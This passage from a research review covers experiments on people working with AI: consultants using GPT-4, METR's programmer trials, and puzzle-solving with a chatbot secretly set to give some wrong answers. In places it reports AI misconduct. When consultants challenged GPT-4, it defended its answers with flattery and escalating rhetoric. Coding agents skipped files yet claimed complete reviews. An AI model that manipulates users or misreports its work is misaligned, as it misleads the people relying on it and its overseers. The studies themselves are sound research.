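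Weaker consultants seemed to benefit most. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that the bottom half improved by 31% and the top half by 11%, down from 43% and 17% in the working paper. These figures compare each person's grade on the shoe launch with GPT-4 to their grade on the earlier exercise without it. The researchers used the same earlier grades to divide the consultants into halves, so the bottom half's improvement may include the natural rebound from a bad first result that Yu and colleagues found among radiologists. The true difference between the halves is probably smaller than reported.

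The working paper also measured how much people copied. For each submitted answer, the researchers found the most similar reply in that person's chat log and calculated

similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text).

The consultants' most common average score for similarity to GPT-4's replies was about 0.87, which is the score of a 1,000-character answer that needs 130 edits to match the reply. Most consultants were close to copying and pasting. Those who copied more received better grades, and those with guidance copied more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that this does not show that people had given up their judgment, since someone might refine a reply through several prompts and then copy the result. The results include no grade for GPT-4's unedited answers, so it is unclear whether the consultants improved on them.

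Grading each consultant separately also misses how similar their ideas are. Ideas for the shoe were more alike among consultants with GPT-4 than among those without it, and ideas from 100 ChatGPT sessions with no consultant involved were more alike still. A firm that asks fifty consultants with GPT-4 for ideas might get much the same list from all of them.

### The loss on the clothing case

Consultants using GPT-4 were on average 19 percentage points less likely to recommend the right brand than those without it, 84.5% of whom chose correctly. The abstract of the published version mistakenly gives this as "19% less likely", but the relative fall is about 23%. The share who gave the wrong recommendation more than doubled, from 15.5% to about 35%.

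This is an error-induced loss in the strict sense, because randomly chosen groups worked on the same case with and without the AI. It is about as large as the loss among the French recruiters who received wrong advice from an algorithm. The 95% interval is roughly 4 to 24 points for GPT-4 without guidance and 14 to 35 points with guidance. Consultants could have ignored GPT-4 and done as well as the unaided group, but 97.6% of those with access in the two experiments used it at least once. The researchers note that the setting strongly encouraged its use, so the loss might be smaller among people who choose when to use it.

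Notes written with GPT-4 read better even when their advice was wrong. Two groups of graders, consultants and business students, scored how clear, persuasive and coherent each note was without knowing the right answer. Wrong notes by people with GPT-4 scored about 7 and right notes by unaided consultants about 6, so a chief executive who judged these notes by their polish would tend to prefer the wrong ones. The working paper called this score "recommendation quality". The published version calls it "subjective coherence quality", which is a better name because the score doesn't measure whether the recommendation is right.

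The gain and the loss are in different units, so the break-even formula does not apply directly, but the clothing notes allow a rough combination. Suppose a note with the wrong brand is worth nothing, and a note with the right brand is worth its coherence score. The average unaided note is worth 84.4% of 5.95, or 5.0 points. This falls to 4.7 with GPT-4 and to 4.5 with guidance. Under this assumption, better writing makes up for more than half of the lost accuracy. A company that risked investing in the wrong brand would probably give the writing less weight.

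Guidance on prompting raised the quality of the shoe launch by a further 0.18 points but lowered accuracy on the clothing case by a further 11 points. This resembles the lumberjack effect from automation research, but the evidence is uneven. The difference in accuracy on the clothing case was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), and the researchers measured copying only in the shoe exercise, so they did not show that guidance led people to hand over more of the clothing case to GPT-4.

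### What one chosen task can establish

GPT-4 failed the clothing case because the researchers designed it as a task that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would do badly without extensive guidance. They tried several versions before settling on this one. According to the working paper, such a task was hard to find because GPT-4 was so capable. The experiment therefore does not show how often consultants meet tasks like this in ordinary work. The difficulty of finding one does not show that they are rare either, because the researchers needed a case that fit into an hour and came with all its documents, and much of what a consultant knows about a client may never be written down.

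The size of the loss also depends on the choice of task. It could be large here because 84.5% of people solved the case alone. A task that both GPT-4 and most consultants got wrong would have produced a smaller loss, and the researchers would have had little reason to use it.

According to the published version, AI can help and harm "the same professionals" within one workflow. However, no consultant did both exercises, so comparing the exercises means comparing different people. The clothing note is better evidence. Consultants who used AI wrote more coherent notes than those who didn't, but chose the wrong brand more often, so one short document contained work on both sides of the frontier.

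It is clear that the consultants made errors but less certain why. Those with GPT-4 spent 18% less time on the clothing case, and those with guidance 30% less. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard concludes that overreliance caused the failure. Reduced effort would explain the shorter times, but consultants could also have saved time by having GPT-4 draft the note while still reading the interviews carefully. Time also fell on the shoe launch, where quality rose. In the recruiter experiment, Dell'Acqua recorded which parts of an application people opened. Similar records of who read the interview notes would have been useful here, but they might not have settled the matter, since Manzey and colleagues found that people can open the right evidence and still miss what it means.

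The working paper states that people who did badly tended to adopt GPT-4's output blindly. Its measure of copying does not support this claim, because it comes from the shoe launch, where people who copied more tended to get better grades. The evidence on how people used GPT-4 in the clothing case comes from later studies of the chat logs.

### How the consultants used GPT-4

Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, divide the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the clothing case into three groups:

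- "Cyborgs" (60%) worked with GPT-4 at every stage. They split the problem into parts, objected to its answers and asked it to check its own work.
- "Centaurs" (14%) did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for limited jobs, such as explaining a method or editing their text.
- "Self-automators" (27%) gave GPT-4 the data and instructions and accepted the result with few or no changes.

Centaurs chose the right brand most often. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. The centaurs' results fit the automation researchers' advice to leave the choice of action to a person. But the consultants chose their own way of working, and only about 34 of them were centaurs. A consultant who had already spotted the contradiction in the interview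 notes had less reason to ask GPT-4 which brand to pick. To find out whether working like a centaur protects people, researchers would have to assign consultants to it at random.

Outright copying cannot explain most of the wrong recommendations. The institute reports that 44% of self-automators, about 29 people, submitted GPT-4's output unmodified. About 85 consultants with GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand, so even if all 29 were among them, about two thirds of the wrong recommendations came from people who had done at least some work on the text.

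Candelon and colleagues also claim that centaurs deepened their business expertise, that cyborgs developed skill with AI, and that self-automators developed neither. The evidence for this is weak, because the exercise lasted at most an hour and they describe how people worked but report no test of what anyone could do afterward.

Some cyborgs questioned GPT-4's answer and still ended up with the wrong brand. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article by Walsh, describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's output by asking for justification or pointing out problems. GPT-4's replies usually defended the original recommendation with more statistics. If the consultant persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, then a wider mix of arguments as the challenges continued. Some replies agreed with the consultant's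 assessment and described what "we" could do, and one suggested that the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

When a consultant asks GPT-4 to justify its answer, the reply is based on the same reading of the same documents. A consultant who treats it as a second opinion becomes more confident with each reply without gaining new evidence. This resembles the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists. Walsh passes on the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat and to have separate AI systems criticize the first one's output. Using other systems helps only if they do not make the same mistake.

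The share of the 19-point loss that came from persuasion is unknown. Walsh's account does not give the accuracy of the 72 consultants or compare them with similar people who asked no questions. Some of the escalation may reflect the length of the conversation, since longer arguments leave more room for every kind of rhetoric. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the sample as 244, which is everyone who had GPT-4 for the clothing case, not just those who challenged it.

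Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the study used a model from 2023. He also doubts that the business case has a correct answer, and adds that a student might reasonably defend an analysis against a professor's judgment. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker, because 84.5% of unaided consultants chose the same brand, which would be unlikely if the evidence were evenly balanced. They all worked for the firm that designed the case, though, so the answer may partly reflect how that firm teaches people to read a spreadsheet. Even if it does, GPT-4 moved consultants away from the conclusion that most of their colleagues reached.

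### Reactions to errors on easy tasks

In the clothing case, consultants had no obvious sign that GPT-4 had failed. A jagged frontier might be less dangerous if people became wary after seeing an AI fail at something easy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Their hypothesis was that errors on easy tasks would reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones, because earlier research had found that people think less of a predictive model when it fails on tasks described as easy.

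Each participant first saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from someone else's prompts. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who cares only about the average payoff and expects the tool to succeed half the time should bid 25 cents.

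People who saw one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who saw three bid 24 cents, and those who saw five bid 21 cents. If these bids are read as forecasts, they put the tool's chance of success at 54%, 48% and 42%, after demonstrations in which it had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The forecasts fell as the demonstrated success rate fell, but by much less. Dislike of risk may explain part of this, as may participants' doubts about the prompts they now had to write themselves.

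Participants bid 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.16). The experiment rules out a large effect, but the data are compatible with a difference of about three cents, as much as the difference between seeing one failure and seeing three. Easy failures did lower people's stated expectations of AI more than hard failures did. In the group that saw five failures, easy failures also lowered the bids of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, though this analysis was exploratory.

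Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of failure if they can see what it is. Calculators, for example, are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, and this doesn't confuse people. In their experiment, the failures clustered at one end of a scale from plain to complicated diagrams, so participants could learn the pattern in ten examples. They propose a follow-up in which the errors depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in a label. That would be closer to the consultants' situation, where details in the interview notes made GPT-4's answer wrong. The bids also measure whether people want to use a tool, not whether they believe its output. A person may know that a chatbot makes silly mistakes and still accept a plausible recommendation from it.

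### After GPT-4

The figures for the clothing case describe GPT-4, a long-superseded model that consultants now have little reason to use. The published article notes that a new model may bring any given task inside the frontier, but it reports no results from a later one. Later models are still uneven, as the mixed record of coding agents illustrates. The article quotes Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI developer, who argued in 2025 that language models improve fastest where a computer can check the answers, because developers can train them by rewarding correct ones. Advice on which clothing brand to invest in has no such automatic check.

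If the clothing case were rerun with a 2026 model that read the interview notes correctly, the loss would disappear and consultants could gain up to 15.5 points, the share who chose the wrong brand unaided. That would show that the model had improved, but not how people respond to its remaining mistakes. To measure those responses, researchers would need a new case that current models fail and most consultants solve.

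Such cases should be harder to find than they were in 2023, and the loss on them could be larger or smaller than 19 points. If the model now fails only on tasks that are hard for everyone, fewer consultants will solve them alone, so the largest possible loss will be smaller. But consultants who have had months of good answers from a model may check it less than they did in 2023, when GPT-4 was only weeks old. An experiment with one model at one date cannot show which effect is stronger.

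## Programmers with code assistants and agents, 2022 to 2026

The consultants had no quick way to test GPT-4's advice about the clothing company, but programmers can test much of what an AI gives them. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a machine, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A test runs the code on an example and compares the result with the right answer. Both usually take seconds or minutes, so programmers find many of an assistant's errors before they do harm.

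Other errors pass every test. Suppose a program should subtract refunds from what a customer owes, but an assistant writes code that ignores them. The program runs, prints plausible totals and passes any test that contains no refunds. Programmers might not notice until a customer complains. Error-induced losses in programming therefore include both the time lost to wrong suggestions that programmers catch and the defects left in the product by those that nobody catches. Most trials have measured only speed or output, not defects.

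### Early trials of speed

GitHub Copilot suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types. Peng and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 professional programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot took 56% less time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that the task was far simpler than most software work and probably resembled many examples in the model's training data. The programmers could also see the tests that their server had to pass. In these conditions the assistant is nearly always right and its mistakes show up at once, so the trial measured a routine gain with almost no loss from errors.

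Later experiments were run at companies. Paradis and colleagues found in 2024 that engineers at Google did a set task about 21% faster with AI. Cui and colleagues gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, who then completed about 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review). Field studies that counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests found increases of 14% to 51%. But all three counts can rise without anyone finishing more work, because the assistant may write longer code for the same task and a developer may split one change into several.

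### Slower with AI, and sure of being faster

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, avoided both problems by using real work and defining each task before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed. They recruited 16 experienced developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task.

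When the coin allowed it, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They earned $150 an hour and reported their own working times, including the time they spent on changes that reviewers asked for. The effect of AI is

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

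so a negative S means that AI saves time. Over 246 tasks, S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A job that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists consulted for the study predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they misjudged the effect of AI specifically, not task times in general. Some reported that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

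Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five:

- the developers were too optimistic about the AI
- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI didn't know unwritten things about the projects that the developers knew
- its code was unreliable

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Screen recordings showed them spending less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reading its output. The researchers warn that the trial was too small to settle which explanations matter.

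A hypothetical example shows how AI can slow people down even if they keep none of its bad code. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and prompting the AI and checking its answer takes 20 minutes. If the code is usable, tidying it takes ten more minutes, so the programmer saves half an hour. If it isn't, the programmer does the task by hand and loses 20 minutes. So G is 30 minutes, L is 20 minutes, and the break-even accuracy is 40%. If only a fifth of the AI's answers are usable, the average task takes 70 minutes. For a newcomer to the project who needs three hours by hand, G rises to 150 minutes and the break-even accuracy falls to about 12%. This may be why the developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best.

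Inexperience with the tool does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Some developers admitted to using AI more than they normally would because they were in an experiment, but their slowdown was also similar. The small sample is a more serious limitation. The raw averages differed by 34%, and the estimate fell to 19% after the researchers adjusted for the developers' own forecasts, which suggested that the tasks with AI were somewhat harder. Becker and colleagues also stress that people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might well gain from the same tools.

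The demanding reviewers on these projects rarely let flawed code through, so most of the AI's mistakes probably made tasks take longer. The trial gives no estimate of how many defects the same tools would leave in projects with laxer review.

### The follow-up with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had switched to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. An agent takes a goal, plans the work, edits files, runs tests and revises its own code with little help. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

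| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 but calls these figures very weak evidence of how much. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One held back any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. If AI halved the time on three of a developer's ten tasks and made no difference to the other seven, and the developer held back those three, the trial would find no effect.

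Some developers declined to take part for the same reason, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran an agent on one task while working on another also found it hard to say how long each had taken. Most of these problems hide benefits of AI, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved. As the tools improve, these problems also make it harder to measure how long developers take without AI, which is the baseline needed to calculate any gain or loss.

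A study of whole companies found more code but no clear increase in finished work. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, which relays an Ars Technica report, Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analyzed records from 2021 to March 2026 at more than 700 software companies. After companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and requests to merge code by 23%. Neither the rate at which companies closed tasks nor the number of releases changed significantly.

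The extra work seems to have moved to the reviewers. The average request took 49% longer to get through, and the share of requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. Either the code had become worse or the reviewers had become stricter about code they knew an AI had written. The companies chose when to adopt agents, so other changes at the same time may explain part of these increases. Even so, a trial that timed only the person writing the code would have missed the reviewers' extra work.

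### Insecure code

A security flaw is a typical silent error, because a program with weak encryption works normally until somebody attacks it. Perry and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Participants with an assistant based on an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer flaws, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

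In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues found much less harm. They asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, where programmers manage memory themselves and can easily make dangerous mistakes. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one, which the researchers concluded was a small effect.

The tasks may explain the difference. Perry's participants made choices such as how to encrypt a message, where a plausible answer can be badly wrong and an ordinary test won't reveal it. Sandoval's students wrote basic functions in a language in which unaided students make many mistakes, so the assistant had little room to make their results worse. Each experiment compared people who had the assistant with people who didn't, without separating the results by whether its suggestions were secure. Each therefore measured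 the net effect of one early model but provides little evidence about what happens when a suggestion is flawed.

### Thirty-six people checking an agent's code

A more recent experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), did control whether the AI was right. They had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python use a coding agent for six short tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an analysis of how AI agents fail, cite the experiment as evidence that people can be confident while missing silent defects.

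The agent wrote correct code for two of the tasks. It wrote code for another two that failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. Its code for the last two had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. One such defect merged two classes in a gym's timetable if the second started at the moment the first ended. Participants had to use the agent and pass the checks before moving on. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

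Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how each of the others slipped through.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Fixed the defect | 28 |
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
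| Recognized the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested for any particular mistake. In five others, the participant had the proof on the screen but did not see what it meant, like the students in the life-support simulation who opened the right readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Participants who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who did not, and went longer without typing. The students who caught the error in the life-support simulation had also slowed down.

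Participants' confidence gave almost no warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, about a point more thorough for the one they caught.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so these percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

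After the first of two rounds of three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round they checked no more often, but their checks were better aimed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. An obvious failure by the agent also seemed to help them fix a silent defect that followed, but one correct piece of code in between may have been enough to undo that effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, and one of 11 when correct code came between them. That last figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

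Like the Pakistani trial of ChatGPT, the experiment can't show whether the AI's errors left anyone worse off than working alone, because every participant used the agent. Unaided programmers also write defects, and could easily have started the second class slightly too early or too late themselves. Four of the six tasks started with faulty code, a rate high enough to put people on guard, but some participants said they checked less because nothing was at stake.

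### Relying on the agent's own account

A programmer with an agent often judges the work by the agent's report, because reading all the code would take too long. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this with an agent that browses the web rather than writes code. In the first of three studies, 12 people used it for tasks such as calculating the savings from annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. One participant trying to order a pizza read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

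The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A clearer account of the work can therefore increase trust in wrong results as well as right ones. The samples are small, and programmers can at least check code by running it, while web search results are harder to check.

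Agents also report unreliably on their own work. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. In another study they cite, agents reported a tool malfunction in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The people in Dissanayake's experiment had the same weakness, so asking an agent to check its own code is least useful for the errors that people are most likely to miss.

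Long tasks make this worse. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, all N steps are right with probability p^N. At 99% per step, this falls below one half after 69 steps. Wang and colleagues note that real agents can recover from mistakes and that one mistake can cause others, so the formula is only a starting point. They also cite an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

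In an analysis of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions, the original mistake came on average about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the end, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. An AI model annotated the runs and may have made errors. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of those the AI traced the failure to an earlier step. A reviewer who sees only the finished code has to work back to a decision the agent made much earlier.

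### Learning a library with AI help

The advanced programmers in Dissanayake's experiment caught more because they knew more, so it matters whether people still learn when an AI writes the code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete short tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. About half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

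The developers with AI scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code, but the developers chose how to use it, as the consultants did.

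The assistant could produce correct code for these tasks, so the 17-point gap is a loss from correct help rather than an error-induced loss. It still matters for later errors, because someone who has not learned how a library works is less able to tell when an AI misuses it. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who had never run a plant by hand. However, the developers took the quiz immediately after a single session, so it does not show whether they would have caught up after a few weeks of using the library.

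### Uneven ability in late 2026

Coding agents are now far better than the tools in METR's first trial, but their ability still varies widely across kinds of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) describes how its researchers use them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

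| Kind of work | Estimated share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

These scores are for AI working alone. At a break-even accuracy of 40%, as in the time example from METR's trial, an agent would save the person in charge time on monitoring but slow them down on serving code. The real threshold differs from task to task, and is much lower where checking is quick. Researchers who know figures like these can decide what to delegate, which the consultants could not do with GPT-4. But they can't tell from the figures which of the assignments an agent reports as finished are wrong, and according to TechRadar, such work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction by a person.

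According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the improvement since March may not come from better agents. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This is strong evidence that they like the tools, but not that they work faster with them, since developers in a METR trial also liked their tools even though the tools slowed them down.

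### The experiment that programming lacks

None of these programming studies compared correct AI help, incorrect AI help and no AI help on the same realistic tasks. METR's trials used real work and included an unaided condition, but did not record when the AI was wrong. The security experiments had an unaided group but did not separate good suggestions from bad ones. Dissanayake and colleagues controlled the AI's errors, but used short exercises and had no unaided group. Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment had all three conditions, but only six radiologists took part.

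Researchers could run a programming version on a copy of a real project with a fixed list of tasks. For each task, they would randomly assign developers who know the code to work with no AI, with an agent whose code is correct, or with an agent whose code has a silent defect. They would record the time each task took, including review, and count the defects that remained. Working on a copy would keep planted defects away from the project's users. Several developers would have to do each task, which is hard to arrange when few people have years of experience on the project.

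The unaided condition would be the hardest to fill. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, higher pay and fixed tasks, all of which would make it harder for developers to avoid working without AI. Developers who have used agents daily for a year may also be slower without AI than they once were, and the baseline would then include that loss of skill.

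## People given right and wrong answers, or left without the AI, 2024 to 2026

It is hard to keep a group of programmers working without AI, but many experiments on shorter tasks include an unaided group. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever scored higher alone, the people or the AI.

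### Better than people, worse than the best of the two

The meta-analysis reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with an AI scored higher than about 74% of people working alone.

| People with an AI compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
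| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The results are compatible because they use different baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI that was right 73% of the time alone. They improved by 14 points with the AI but were still 4 points less accurate than it was. The −0.23 measures shortfalls like those 4 points, so it does not mean that AI made people worse.

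The same researchers gave people an equally accurate AI for classifying photographs of birds. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI overall are also better at knowing when to trust it.

The formula from *Beyond AI advice*, which assumes that people and the AI err independently, supports this. The hotel reviewers would have reached 69% by switching to the AI's answer in 78% of disagreements, whether it was right or wrong, so they could have got their score without being able to tell good advice from bad. The bird classifiers could not have improved that way, because the AI was less accurate than they were. Even if they never gave up a right answer, they must have accepted the AI's correction on at least about 65% of the mistakes where the AI was right.

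The kind of task also mattered. When choosing from a fixed set of options, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.27). When creating something, such as text or an image, they did slightly better (g = +0.19), though this rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Only three of the experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that helps.

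Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any single one. The experiments also predate most research on chatbots. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a later paper that starts from this meta-analysis, emphasizes what people learn. Someone who never finds out which of the AI's answers were wrong has little chance to learn when to trust it.

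### Puzzles with a secretly unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled a chatbot's answers to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, which an overall average combines. Participants answered seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

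In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a laboratory. A randomly chosen third worked alone, and the others could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. Which puzzles it got wrong varied at random, so the hard ones could not fall mostly among those it got right or mostly among those it got wrong, as happened with the Swedish eardrum photographs.

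The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether motivation would protect them. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither. Everyone solved one randomly placed puzzle without the chatbot as a baseline.

| | Unaided | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Break-even accuracy |
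|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 25.2 | 14.3 | 36% |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 26.1 | 11.7 | 31% |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 16.8 | 18.7 | 53% |

In the first experiment, wrong answers left participants worse off than working alone, but this loss was smaller than the gain from right answers. A chatbot that was wrong on almost two thirds of the puzzles would have left these participants no worse off than working alone. One reason is that the puzzles are hard, so unaided people had more to gain than to lose. Participants could also tell good advice from bad to some extent. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

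These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect while it stayed closed, wrong advice lowered scores by about 27 points on the puzzles where people asked for it, and right advice raised them by about 46. The assumption is reasonable because participants in the later experiments who used the chatbot at most once scored about the same as unaided people.

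Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Across their experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time. As in the Swedish study, this figure is larger than the loss caused by the AI's errors. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the intuitive one, and more than half of unaided answers were wrong. Some of the people counted as surrendering had probably already chosen the same answer and asked the chatbot to confirm it.

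The chatbot also raised people's average confidence rating to 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Chatbot users' confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. People who said they trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less.

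Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the work as a correction to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking, with AI as a third system. The experiments do not test that theory against automation bias, a simpler explanation that also predicts people will follow a machine's wrong answers. The accuracy figures would look the same under either explanation.

### Time pressure and bonuses

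The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Their unaided accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for those with unlimited time. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit increased the gain from right answers and reduced the loss from wrong ones. With unlimited time, they scored 80.0% when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. With 30 seconds, they scored 71.3% and 12.1%.

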